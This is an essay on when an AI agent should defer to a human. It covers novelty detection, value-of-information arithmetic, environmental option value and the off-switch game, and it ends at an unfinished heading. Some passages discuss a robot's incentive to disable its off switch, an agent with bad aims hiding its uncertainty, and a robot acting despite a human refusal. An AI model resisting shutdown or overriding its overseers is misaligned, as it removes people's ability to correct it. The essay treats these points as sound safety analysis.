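# Deciding when a novel situation warrants deferring to a human: stakes, irreversibility and the value of information

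## Why unfamiliarity alone cannot tell an agent when to ask

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or moving a robot arm, and chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. Developers usually train an agent on examples or in a practice environment, then deploy it in a setting that only partly resembles its training. Users tend to give it open-ended tasks ("tidy the project directory", "make the coffee") and let it work out the steps, so almost every step involves something nobody foresaw. The agent should usually carry on, but occasionally it should stop and leave the decision to a person. The rule that determines when it stops is called its trigger.

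Deference means handing a decision to a human or other supervisor, or pausing for an answer, instead of acting on one's own judgement. The agent can ask a question and continue once it has an answer, pause, or abandon the task. It can also hand over control, as a robotic vehicle does when a human driver takes the wheel in an emergency. While it waits, or if nobody can answer, it can fall back on a default that its designers consider safe, which is often to do nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitors detect that a learned component has become unreliable. For example, a delivery drone whose vision fails can land, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous.

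Designers of software assistants had to decide when their software should interrupt users long before language models existed. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a late-1990s project led by Eric Horvitz that could decide when to open a dialogue with the user and when to intervene. An obvious first rule for an agent that works unattended is to ask whenever the situation is new.

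### An agent is always somewhat out of distribution

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the situations in deployment come from a different distribution. An input is out of distribution if it was unlikely under the training distribution. Novelty is a looser term for how much a situation differs from those in the agent's training and past experience.

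Distribution shift can cause harm. Plaut's February 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites a 2018 study in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It also cites US accident investigators' finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

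Plaut argues that no training programme can remove the shift between training and deployment. Training cannot cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and the world keeps changing afterwards, so an agent may meet a situation that was not possible when it was trained. Sinha and colleagues give examples from robotics. Every household differs from the laboratory where a household robot was developed, because clothes, pots and pans vary between homes and countries. Even if a self-driving car's training data include all kinds of weather, the car will probably meet only one kind on a given trip, so the stream of images on that trip differs from the shuffled mixture it was trained on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in many realistic settings an agent never sees exactly the same input twice.

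Literal novelty is a weak signal in high-dimensional data because almost every new point is novel. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often a new data point falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. The paper counts a point outside the hull as an extrapolation because it is not a blend of known examples. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Real images showed the same pattern. In the internal features of a trained image network, about 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images at 10 feature dimensions, about 26% at 20 and about 1% at 30.

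These test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the result concerns ordinary new data rather than distribution shift. Image classifiers do well on such test sets even though nearly every test image is an extrapolation. An agent that asked for help whenever it had to extrapolate would therefore ask constantly, mostly about inputs it could handle.

A rule that the agent should ask only when the shift is large enough needs a way to measure the shift, and Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of what makes data out of distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves each application to define the relevant "distribution". It also offers an alternative definition, under which the inputs to detect are those to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. To use that definition, whoever builds the detector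 must already know where the model will go wrong.

### The coffee robot and the vase

Training an agent to generalise correctly cannot resolve every case of distribution shift, although systems often do generalise well. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is a vase on the surface. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three, so the robot could not work out which is true, however well it generalises.

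The robot may recognise the vase and predict exactly what will happen if its arm swings through it, but it is missing information about what the owner wants. A policy that values only the coffee and one that also values the owner's belongings produce the same movements on an uncluttered surface and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent may have learned to predict correctness or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they make different predictions about code written to fool the engineer.

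Plaut grants that developers could put vases into the training data, but replies that they cannot do the same for every object and circumstance, least of all for those that do not exist yet. The robot also cannot safely learn by experiment, because it might find out that a vase is precious by breaking it. Plaut and colleagues explain that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works, which is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm.

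So the missing fact has to come from someone who knows it. Plaut proposes that the agent learn to recognise when it is out of distribution or uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. One person might then oversee many agents. Having a person check every action would be the most cautious arrangement, but Plaut rejects it because there will not be enough people as the number of agents grows, and a person may respond too slowly to verify each action before the agent takes it. A second AI system could do the checking, but it could misgeneralise too.

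Plaut accepts the objection that supervision might become unmanageable at some ratio of agents to supervisors, even if agents are supervised only when they ask. He answers that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes domains if people cannot at least partly supervise them, though he admits that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. He also accepts a second objection, that an agent with bad aims would probably hide its uncertainty. He intends the method as part of training, where designers leave the agent unsure of its true objective so that it has a reason to ask, and not as a way to catch a hostile system after deployment.

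The vase example is a good argument for having a supervisor within reach, but it does much less to show which situations an agent should refer to the supervisor. If, as the argument assumes, an agent is out of distribution at nearly every step, then asking whenever it is out of distribution comes close to the constant supervision that the proposal was meant to replace. Plaut's full proposal is broader, since it also mentions uncertainty and says that an agent should defer risky decisions. The narrower version has supporters too. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) recommends research agents that tell the researcher when a task lies outside their training distribution and offer several approaches without vouching for any. It also recommends a benchmark that rewards escalation over confident wrong answers. That may suit research, where the researcher is already following the work,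 but it is harder to recommend for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day.

### What a pure novelty trigger costs

Suppose an office agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day. (These numbers are invented.) If its supervisor had to approve every action, they would have about 14 seconds for each. A novelty detector that flags only the strangest 5% would reduce this to 100 questions a day, or about one every five minutes. For perhaps 4 of these, the supervisor's answer would prevent a serious mistake. The other 96 are about harmless things like an odd file name, a web page with a new layout, or a spreadsheet in a language the agent has rarely met. The supervisor is interrupted all day, and by the sixtieth harmless question will probably have started to approve without reading.

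A stricter threshold can reduce the questions to a number the supervisor can handle, but it still ranks actions by strangeness when it should rank them by importance. If a detector flags 100 actions, 4 of which are important enough to ask about, and strangeness is unrelated to importance, then flagging only the 20 strangest keeps, on average, 0.8 of those 4.

Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose vision system misses both a distant bird, of a breed that never appeared in its training data, and a nearby tree. The bird may be the more novel object, but the drone is likely to hit the tree. The stakes are therefore higher for the tree, where stakes are the difference in outcome between the best available action and the mistake the agent might make.

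A novelty trigger can also fail to fire when the agent ought to stop. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World* (2026) tests tool-using agents on tasks that cannot be completed, either because the request leaves out necessary information or because the available tools cannot carry it out. The agent should recognise this and decline, instead of inventing the missing detail or reporting a false success. Both problems can arise in familiar requests, and a request to book a flight, for example, may lack a date. Plaut likewise notes that some failures in deployment were already present in training, where developers either missed them because they were rare or judged them acceptable.

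One remedy is a detector that responds only to changes that affect the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes one for robots. It counts a new set of environments as out of distribution only if the robot's expected performance there is worse than it was in training. If a drone's flying does not depend on colour or lighting, its detector should ignore a change in either but fire when the obstacles become denser. The method derives a bound on how badly the robot should perform under training conditions and raises the alarm when its observed performance is worse than that. It needs only a handful of trials and guarantees limits on false alarms and misses.

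This is an improvement because it ties the alarm to consequences, but the detector can't work until the robot has completed a run and measured how well it did. That is fine for grasping unfamiliar objects, since dropping one in the first few trials does little harm, but an agent about to delete the only copy of something needs the warning before it acts. Detectors that look only at the input can warn in time. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular kinds mistake an uncertain prediction or an unusual internal representation for being out of distribution.

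### The value of an answer

Using decision theory, an agent can estimate how much better it would choose if it knew the answer to its question, rather than measure how unfamiliar the situation is. The UBC Wiki illustrates this with a bet on a sports match, where the value of knowing the result in advance is the most that a gambler would pay a fortune teller to reveal it. Formally, the value of information is the expected value of the best choice after the answer arrives, minus the expected value of the best choice now. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the human effort, delay and lost work that the request causes.

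Suppose an agent clearing disk space finds a folder of a kind it has never seen. Deleting the folder gains 10 if nobody needs it and loses 1,000 if somebody does, and the probability that somebody needs it is 1%. Leaving the folder alone gains 0, and asking the owner subtracts 2 from the result. These numbers are also invented.

Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so without an answer from the owner, the agent's best choice is to leave the folder, which is worth 0. If the agent asks, the owner will say to go ahead 99 times in 100, for a gain of 10, and to stop once in 100, for a gain of 0. The average gain is 9.9, which is also the value of information because the agent would otherwise get 0. After subtracting 2 for asking the question, the agent is still 7.9 ahead, so it should ask.

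Now suppose the system keeps a backup, so deleting a folder that somebody needs means a loss of only 20 in time and annoyance. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. The answer would still raise this to 9.9, but that gain of 0.2 is smaller than the loss of 2 from asking. The agent should therefore delete the folder without asking. The folder is as unfamiliar as before, and somebody is just as likely to need it, but the possible loss is smaller because the deletion can be reversed.

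| Case | Delete now | Leave it | Value of information | Ask, after the cost of 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10, loss 1,000 | −0.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 | Ask |
| Gain 10, loss 20 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 7.9 | Delete |
| Gain 1, loss 1,000 | −9.01 | 0 | 0.99 | −1.01 | Leave it |

The last row shows that high stakes do not always call for a question. If deleting the folder would free only a trivial amount of space, the agent should leave it alone without asking. Let G be the gain, L the loss, p the probability that somebody needs the folder and c the burden of asking. The value of information is the smaller of (1 − p)G, the gain the agent expects to forgo if it keeps the folder without asking, and pL, the loss it expects if it deletes the folder without asking. Asking is worthwhile only when both exceed c. With G at 10, p at 1% and c at 2, the agent should delete the folder without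 asking if L is below 200 and ask if L is above 200.

The same calculation applies to an agent that asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the office agent asks 100 questions a day and each costs 2, for a total of 200. If 4 of the answers are each worth 9.9, like the one about the folder with no backup, and the other 96 are worth nothing, the total benefit is 39.6. An agent that could identify those 4 questions and ask only them would get the same benefit at a cost of 8.

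The example assumes that the owner always answers correctly, but the UBC Wiki distinguishes the value of perfect information from that of imperfect information. If the owner wrongly approves the deletion of a needed folder one time in ten, the expected value after the answer drops from 9.9 to 8.9, and the question is still well worth asking. If the owner approves everything without looking, the answer is worth nothing. Following it amounts to deleting blindly, which has an expected value of −0.1, so the agent would do better to leave the folder alone. This is a further reason to worry about the 96 pointless questions, since they wear down the attention the owner needs to answer the other 4 well.

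Irreversibility affects this calculation through the size of the loss. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" because some errors cannot be reversed but can be adequately repaired. If the folder's owner cannot recover the original files but can rebuild them in an hour, the loss is that hour. Irreversibility also matters because an agent that leaves the folder alone today can still delete it tomorrow, when it may know more. Economists call this advantage of waiting "option value", and the one-shot calculation leaves it out.

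### Stakes in a situation the agent does not understand

The rule is easy to apply when somebody supplies p, G and L, but an agent has to estimate them, and its estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the true probability that somebody needs the folder is 1%, but the agent puts it at 0.1% because it has deleted many temporary folders without complaint. It estimates that deleting now is worth 8.99 and that the answer is worth only 1, so it deletes the folder without asking. The true expected result of deleting is −0.1, whereas that of asking is 7.9. An agent that estimates the probability correctly but puts the loss at 100 instead of 1,000 makes the same mistake.

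Novelty still matters to the decision because it is evidence that the agent's estimates of p and L may be badly wrong, even though a folder's strangeness does not make it dangerous. The coffee robot has a harder problem because it has no estimate of the loss at all. Nothing in its training bears on whether the vase is worth anything, and it needs that estimate to work out whether to ask. Some designs reason instead from the worst outcome the agent considers plausible. Others rely on the supervisor's past answers in similar situations or on the agent's own stated probabilities, and each of these substitutes can fail in a different way.

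## Irreversible land development and the value of waiting to learn

The one-shot folder calculation left out option value, the advantage of delaying an irreversible step until better information arrives. Environmental economists worked out how to measure it in the 1970s, while studying whether governments should allow development on wild land. In 1974, papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry showed that replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages favours irreversible projects too much when better information is coming. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counts himself among the generations of analysts who used this shortcut.

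### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present the model in notation that Hanemann had introduced a few years earlier. A planner decides what share of a tract of wild land to develop now (d₁) and what share to develop later (d₂). Neither share can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. Development is irreversible because d₂ cannot be negative, so the planner can develop more land later but cannot turn developed land back into wilderness.

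The planner knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on an unknown quantity θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows on the land. Each benefit includes the yield of the developed land and the value of the remaining wild land. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the planner does best to develop either the whole tract or none of it.

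They compare two cases. In the first, the planner learns nothing more about θ before the second period, and the expected value of choosing d₁ is

V∗(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + max E[B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)],

where E stands for the expected value and the planner picks the d₂ that gives the maximum. In the second case, the planner learns θ before choosing d₂, and the expected value is

V̂(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + E[max B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)].

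The formulas differ only in the order of "max" and "E". Without learning, the planner averages over the possible values of θ and then picks one plan. With learning, the planner picks the best plan for each value of θ, and the average comes afterwards.

If the planner develops everything now, there is no choice left in the second period, so information cannot help and V̂(1) equals V∗(1). If the planner preserves the land, information can help. Option value (OV) is how much it helps:

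OV = V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Option value cannot be negative. A planner who learns θ can ignore it and follow the plan that looked best on average, so the chance to learn cannot make the expected result worse. It improves the expected result if some realistic value of θ would lead the planner to drop that plan. The general theorem is Jensen's inequality.

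This argument doesn't require the planner to dislike risk, because the planner only compares expected values. Economists also use "option value" for an older idea, the premium that a risk-averse person would pay to keep something like a park available. Fisher notes that this premium can be negative. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the older one.

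A planner who expects to learn therefore has less reason to develop the whole tract now than one who does not. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, warn that this conclusion does not always hold when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. It still holds if the tract divides into plots with independent benefits, because the planner can then apply the all-or-nothing test to each plot separately.

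### A project with a 10% chance of disaster

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) reduces the uncertainty to two outcomes, one good and one bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developed land yields either 10 (with probability 0.9) or −50 (with probability 0.1) in the second period, while wild land yields 0. The average yield from development is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

A planner who preserves the land now and expects to learn nothing will develop it in the second period, for an expected value of 4. If the planner instead expects to learn the outcome before then, they will develop only if the outcome is good, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value is the difference, 5.

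Developing now yields the first-period gain plus 4, while waiting to learn is worth 9, so developing now is better only if the first-period gain is more than 5. A planner who overlooked the coming information would develop for any first-period gain above zero.

The threshold of 5 is the probability of the bad outcome times its size, 0.1 × 50. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the threshold, because a planner who waits still collects that outcome in the second period. Even if it were 100 instead of 10, the planner would have no extra reason to hurry. By waiting, the planner gives up only the first-period gain and avoids the bad outcome.

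Option value and the threshold can differ. If the bad outcome were −100, development would be worth −1 on average, and a planner with no prospect of learning would leave the land wild in the second period. News would then be worth 9, because it would let the planner develop in the good case. The threshold would be 10, since the first-period gain must cover both the average loss of 1 and the option value of 9.

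Fisher and Hanemann wrote their 1985 note to answer the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had disputed the claim that option value is always positive. They thought he had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the original example, a first-period gain of 8 makes developing now worth 12. Waiting is worth 9, which is 3 less, even though option value is still 5.

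### The wild maize of Jalisco

In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of maize that botanists had found in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant is perennial, whereas farmers must replant ordinary maize every year. A successful hybrid of the two could make maize cheaper to grow, but clearing the land before the discovery would have ruled this out.

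Fisher and Hanemann start from estimated supply and demand curves for maize in the United States. In the best case, a new hybrid would lower the price at which farmers begin to supply maize from about $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, which would benefit consumers and producers by $6.82 billion a year. They assume a 25% chance that preservation brings any benefit. For development, they assume a benefit of at most $7 billion and a 90% chance that it is positive.

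With these assumptions, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value is $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop now only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop for any positive difference.

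Option value is about a tenth of the expected benefit of development here, even though development looks four times as good as preservation on average. If the two uncertainties are independent, the figures imply that preservation would still turn out to be better about one time in five.

The example is only partly realistic. Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities themselves, and they admit to "cheating", since botanists had already found the plant. They suggest reading the option value as of 1976, the year before the discovery.

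There are few estimates of option value from real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries. It also describes a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The researchers estimated that, to accept an improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value, people would need compensation of over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, and the two results are too far apart to suggest a typical size for option value.

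### Information is worth nothing to someone who will not use it

Fisher and Hanemann explain that option value is the value of information conditional on the planner preserving the land in the first period. The unconditional value is what the information is worth when the planner can make the best first-period choice in each case, which may be to develop immediately.

The table uses the example with outcomes of 10 and −50 and varies the first-period gain.

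| First-period gain | Develop now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Value of information | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| −1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

With a first-period gain of 8, the planner should develop now whether or not news is coming, so the news is worth nothing. With a gain of 3, the news changes the first-period choice from developing to waiting, but the planner gives up 7 to get 9, so the news is worth only 2. With a gain of −1, the planner would have waited anyway, so option value and the value of information are equal. Option value is therefore never smaller than the value of information and can be much larger.

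The same distinction matters in the design of AI agents. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that can check a stored memory before relying on it. The paper values a check by comparing the value of the agent's best decision before the check with the expected value of its best decision afterwards. It proves that a different score, the expected reduction in the risk of the action the agent already has in mind, is never positive. If the agent will take that action whatever the check reveals, good and bad news average out to the original risk, so the expected reduction is zero even before subtracting the resources the check uses. An agent that used this score would never check anything. In the land example, a planner who is bound to develop gets an average of 4 with or without the news, and the average rises to 9 only if the planner can still decide not to develop.

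### When acting is the only way to learn

In the model, θ becomes known in the second period whatever the planner does in the first. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development produces the information. Their example of dependent learning is offshore drilling in California, where an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

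Dependent learning strengthens the case for developing some land now, and the right amount depends on how much development it takes to get the answer. Suppose that, in the land example, nobody learns anything unless the planner develops at least a tenth of the tract, and that the first-period gain from developing all of it is 3. Developing a tenth now brings in 0.3. If the news is good, the planner develops the rest and receives 10, and if it is bad, the loss is only 5. The expected total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.8, compared with 7 for developing everything at once and 4 for waiting and learning nothing.

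*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) gives companies similar advice about adopting AI. It models a firm that can deploy a system now at an irrecoverable cost, wait, or run a limited pilot. By waiting, the firm learns how far the technology has advanced. It can learn how well the technology works in its own organisation only by running a pilot, and it can still decide not to deploy the system afterwards.

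Fisher and Krutilla cite work by W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser showing that it can even be worth developing some land to find out whether the development is reversible. But a small trial is useful only if its results arrive before the harm spreads. Their example is the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators. Most of the gas escapes after people have scrapped the appliance, and the skin cancers that result from a thinner ozone layer appear later still. Much of the damage would already be under way before anyone could observe the trial's outcome.

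Fisher and Hanemann believe that independent learning is more common in decisions about wild land, because researchers can study a plant without clearing its habitat. For an agent, the more common kind of learning will depend on the task. The coffee robot could find out whether the vase is precious by breaking it, which is dependent learning that comes too late to save the vase, or it could ask the owner. But if an agent is unsure whether a program will run, the quickest way to find out may be to run it on a copy of the data.

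### When waiting does damage too

In the basic model, the planner loses only the first-period gain by waiting, but delay can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of climate policy, governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that warming is irreversible. When acting and waiting both cause irreversible losses, waiting is no longer the better choice by default.

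In an exercise from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner can set climate policy now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The benefit of waiting is proportional to how much the estimate reduces the variance of the planner's beliefs. The exercise then adds a penalty for harm that becomes permanent during the wait. If the penalty is large enough, the planner should act now, even though waiting would still provide the same information.

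The opportunity to develop can also disappear while the planner waits. Suppose the first-period gain in the land example is 3 and the opportunity disappears with probability q. Developing now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9(1 − q), so waiting is better only if q is below about 22%.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, build this trade-off into agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each stage, their method separates the actions that are about to expire from those that will remain available. For the actions that will remain, the information gain is the expected value of choosing after the next news arrives minus the expected value of choosing before it. This has the same form as option value. If the gain is at least as large as the greatest possible loss from delay, the agent can leave those actions for later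 and consider only the expiring ones. If it is smaller, the test is inconclusive, and the agent has to compare the actions individually.

They tested the idea in a simulated ordering problem. A cheap supplier stops taking orders before the demand forecast improves, while a more expensive one keeps taking them without raising its price. Agents that had to delay expensive orders until the forecast improved earned 132.5 more on average in new test cases than agents that could place either kind early (95% confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0). Delaying expensive orders cost nothing in this version, so the restriction ruled out no useful choices and made the problem easier to learn.

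Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge for late orders. They calculated that above about 0.54 per unit, the best plan sometimes included placing an expensive order early. In training, agents that always postponed these orders did better on average than agents that could place some of them early when the surcharge was 0 or 0.5, but worse when it was 1 or more. A rule to wait whenever possible therefore works well only when delay adds little expense.

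### When reversal is possible at a price

Few real actions are as final as development in the model. Fisher and Krutilla call a decision reversible if its consequences are easy to change and the losses are negligible. A manufacturer that makes too many units can produce fewer next time, but one that builds too large a factory may never recover the money. One option in a choice can also be easier to reverse than the other. If Congress preserves the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, it can still decide to use them for power later, but if it allows power stations to draw off the hot water, no later decision will bring the geysers back.

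Some actions fall between these extremes because they can be undone at a cost. The OECD mentions a cleared forest, which may grow back looking much the same but with a different ecology. Suppose the planner in the land example could avoid the loss of 50 by restoring developed land for a price of r. The planner would do so whenever r was below 50, so developing now would be worth the first-period gain plus 9 − 0.1r, while waiting would still be worth 9. Developing now would therefore be better only if the first-period gain exceeded 0.1r, which is 1 if restoration costs 10 and zero if it is free.

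As with the folder's backup, the decision depends on how much of the loss remains after the repair. Even a loss that cannot be repaired at all does not rule out the action. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher, who wrote that irreversibility serves to "reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment popularized a related concept among business economists. They define option value as the value of an investment when a firm can make it now or later, learning in the meantime, minus its value when the firm must decide now or never. Fisher argued in 1997 that this was equivalent to the environmental concept. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts that Mensink and Requate found an error in his proof in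 2005, and that Fisher then conceded that the two concepts are equal only in special cases.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the environmental version measures the value of learning if the planner waits, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's version measures how much better waiting is than the best now-or-never choice. In the land example, with first-period gains of 8, 3 and −1, Dixit and Pindyck's value is 0, 2 and 6 respectively, while the environmental value is always 5.

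The two concepts also lead to different rules. If Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive, the firm should wait. A positive environmental option value still has to be weighed against the gain from acting now, which may be larger. It would be a mistake to make an agent defer whenever environmental option value is above zero, because it is above zero in almost any case where news might change a later choice.

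### What the model implies for an agent's trigger

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies these ideas to digital actions with consequences beyond the computer, such as executing a trade or publishing a court sentence. Li argues that most AI systems commit too early because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation of expected value and leave out the value of keeping options open. Li concludes that optimisation is the wrong approach where errors are unbounded and unrecoverable.

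The economic model implies that an agent that compares only "delete" with "keep forever" will delete too readily. The planner in the model also maximises expected value, but it reaches the right decision because it includes "wait, learn, then choose" among its options. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that option value results from a properly structured analysis and is not a separate benefit to add to it. If an agent already includes waiting among its options, a bonus for waiting would count the same advantage twice.

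For an agent that cannot plan ahead in this way, a designer could add a penalty. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a tax on immediate development that would lead a short-sighted planner to the right choice. In the land example, a tax of 5 does this. But the correct tax depends on the case, and it is zero if no new information is expected. A fixed penalty on every irreversible action would stop the agent from acting even when it has nothing to learn by waiting.

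*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives another reason to delay. It describes a robot whose objective is to preserve people's ability to pursue their goals. If someone orders an irreversible action, obeying takes away that person's ability to reverse the choice, so the robot has a reason to delay or ask for confirmation. Delay is valuable because it keeps the person in control, as well as for what the robot might learn. This may suit a household robot, but the designer must also decide how much delay people will tolerate to keep the ability to reverse choices they may never want to reverse.

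The basic model suggests that, before an irreversible action, an agent should estimate the probability that the action is a mistake, the unrecoverable loss if it is, and the chance of discovering the mistake in time by waiting. If the product of the three is greater than the loss from delay, the agent should wait. That loss is only the difference in value between acting now and acting later, which can be tiny even if the action is valuable.

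Suppose the office agent wants to delete a folder, a wrong deletion would cost 500, and the probability that somebody needs the folder is 1%. The owner is away and cannot answer. Each day's delay costs 0.1 in disk space. If somebody does need the folder, there is a 10% chance each day that they will open it, which would show the agent that it is needed. The first day of waiting saves an expected 0.01 × 500 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 it costs. Each day that nobody opens the folder makes it less likely that anyone needs it. After 16 such days, waiting another day would save less than 0.1, so the agent should delete the folder, even though it is still not certain that nobody needs it.

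If nobody would open the folder before its deletion, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and would lose 0.1 a day. Fisher likewise argues that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the investor learns by waiting. Pausing therefore helps an agent only if it can learn something that could still change its decision. It may learn this just by waiting, but in many tasks the missing fact is what a person wants, and the agent will find that out sooner by asking.

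## The off-switch game and the value of deferring to a person

An agent that doesn't know what a person wants can often find out by asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with one robot and one human. It was written to study the related worry that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The robot in the game instead tries to maximise the human's utility, a number for how much the human values an outcome, without knowing what that utility is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any agent that can leave a decision to a person, so it also applies to deciding when to ask.

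### Three choices and what each is worth

The robot moves first. It can take a particular action immediately, which gives the human a utility U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

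A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0, so the three choices are worth

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)].

With the numbers from the land example, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 4 in expectation, switching off 0 and waiting 9. Waiting is worth 5 more than acting, and this difference is the value of the human's information. As in the folder example, it equals the smaller of the expected gain the robot forgoes by switching off (0.9 × 10 = 9) and the expected loss it risks by acting (0.1 × 50 = 5). By waiting, the robot in effect learns whether U is positive, and in the original game this takes nothing off its payoff.

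Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives in this game, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds however confident the robot is, but the gain shrinks as its confidence grows. If the bad outcome had a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, waiting would gain only 0.05.

The result depends on the human's choice being linked to U. If the off switch tripped at random, waiting would give a mixture of acting and doing nothing, and its expected value would never exceed that of the better option.

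### When the person makes mistakes

People also make bad decisions. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 50 = 9 − 14e.

This is more than 4, the value of acting without asking, only when e is below 5/14, or about 36%. If e were 40%, a refusal would raise the probability of the bad outcome only from 10% to about 14%, and the action would still be worth about 1.4 on average. By its own calculation, the robot should act even after a refusal, so it has no reason to ask.

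If each request reduces the payoff by c, the limit on e falls to (5 − c)/14. When c is 2, as in the folder example, the human's error rate must be below about 21%.

Wängberg and colleagues let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. If the human rejects a good action with probability r and approves a bad one with probability w, waiting is worth 9(1 − r) − 5w. If the human rejects everything, waiting is worth 0, the same as switching off, so such a supervisor is no more useful than one who approves everything.

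Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human wrongly rejects the +10 action about 27% of the time but wrongly approves the −50 action less than 1% of the time, so waiting is worth about 6.5. This assumption favours asking. People probably take more care over decisions that look important, but in an unfamiliar situation they may not recognise which decisions are important.

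### Two reasons not to defer

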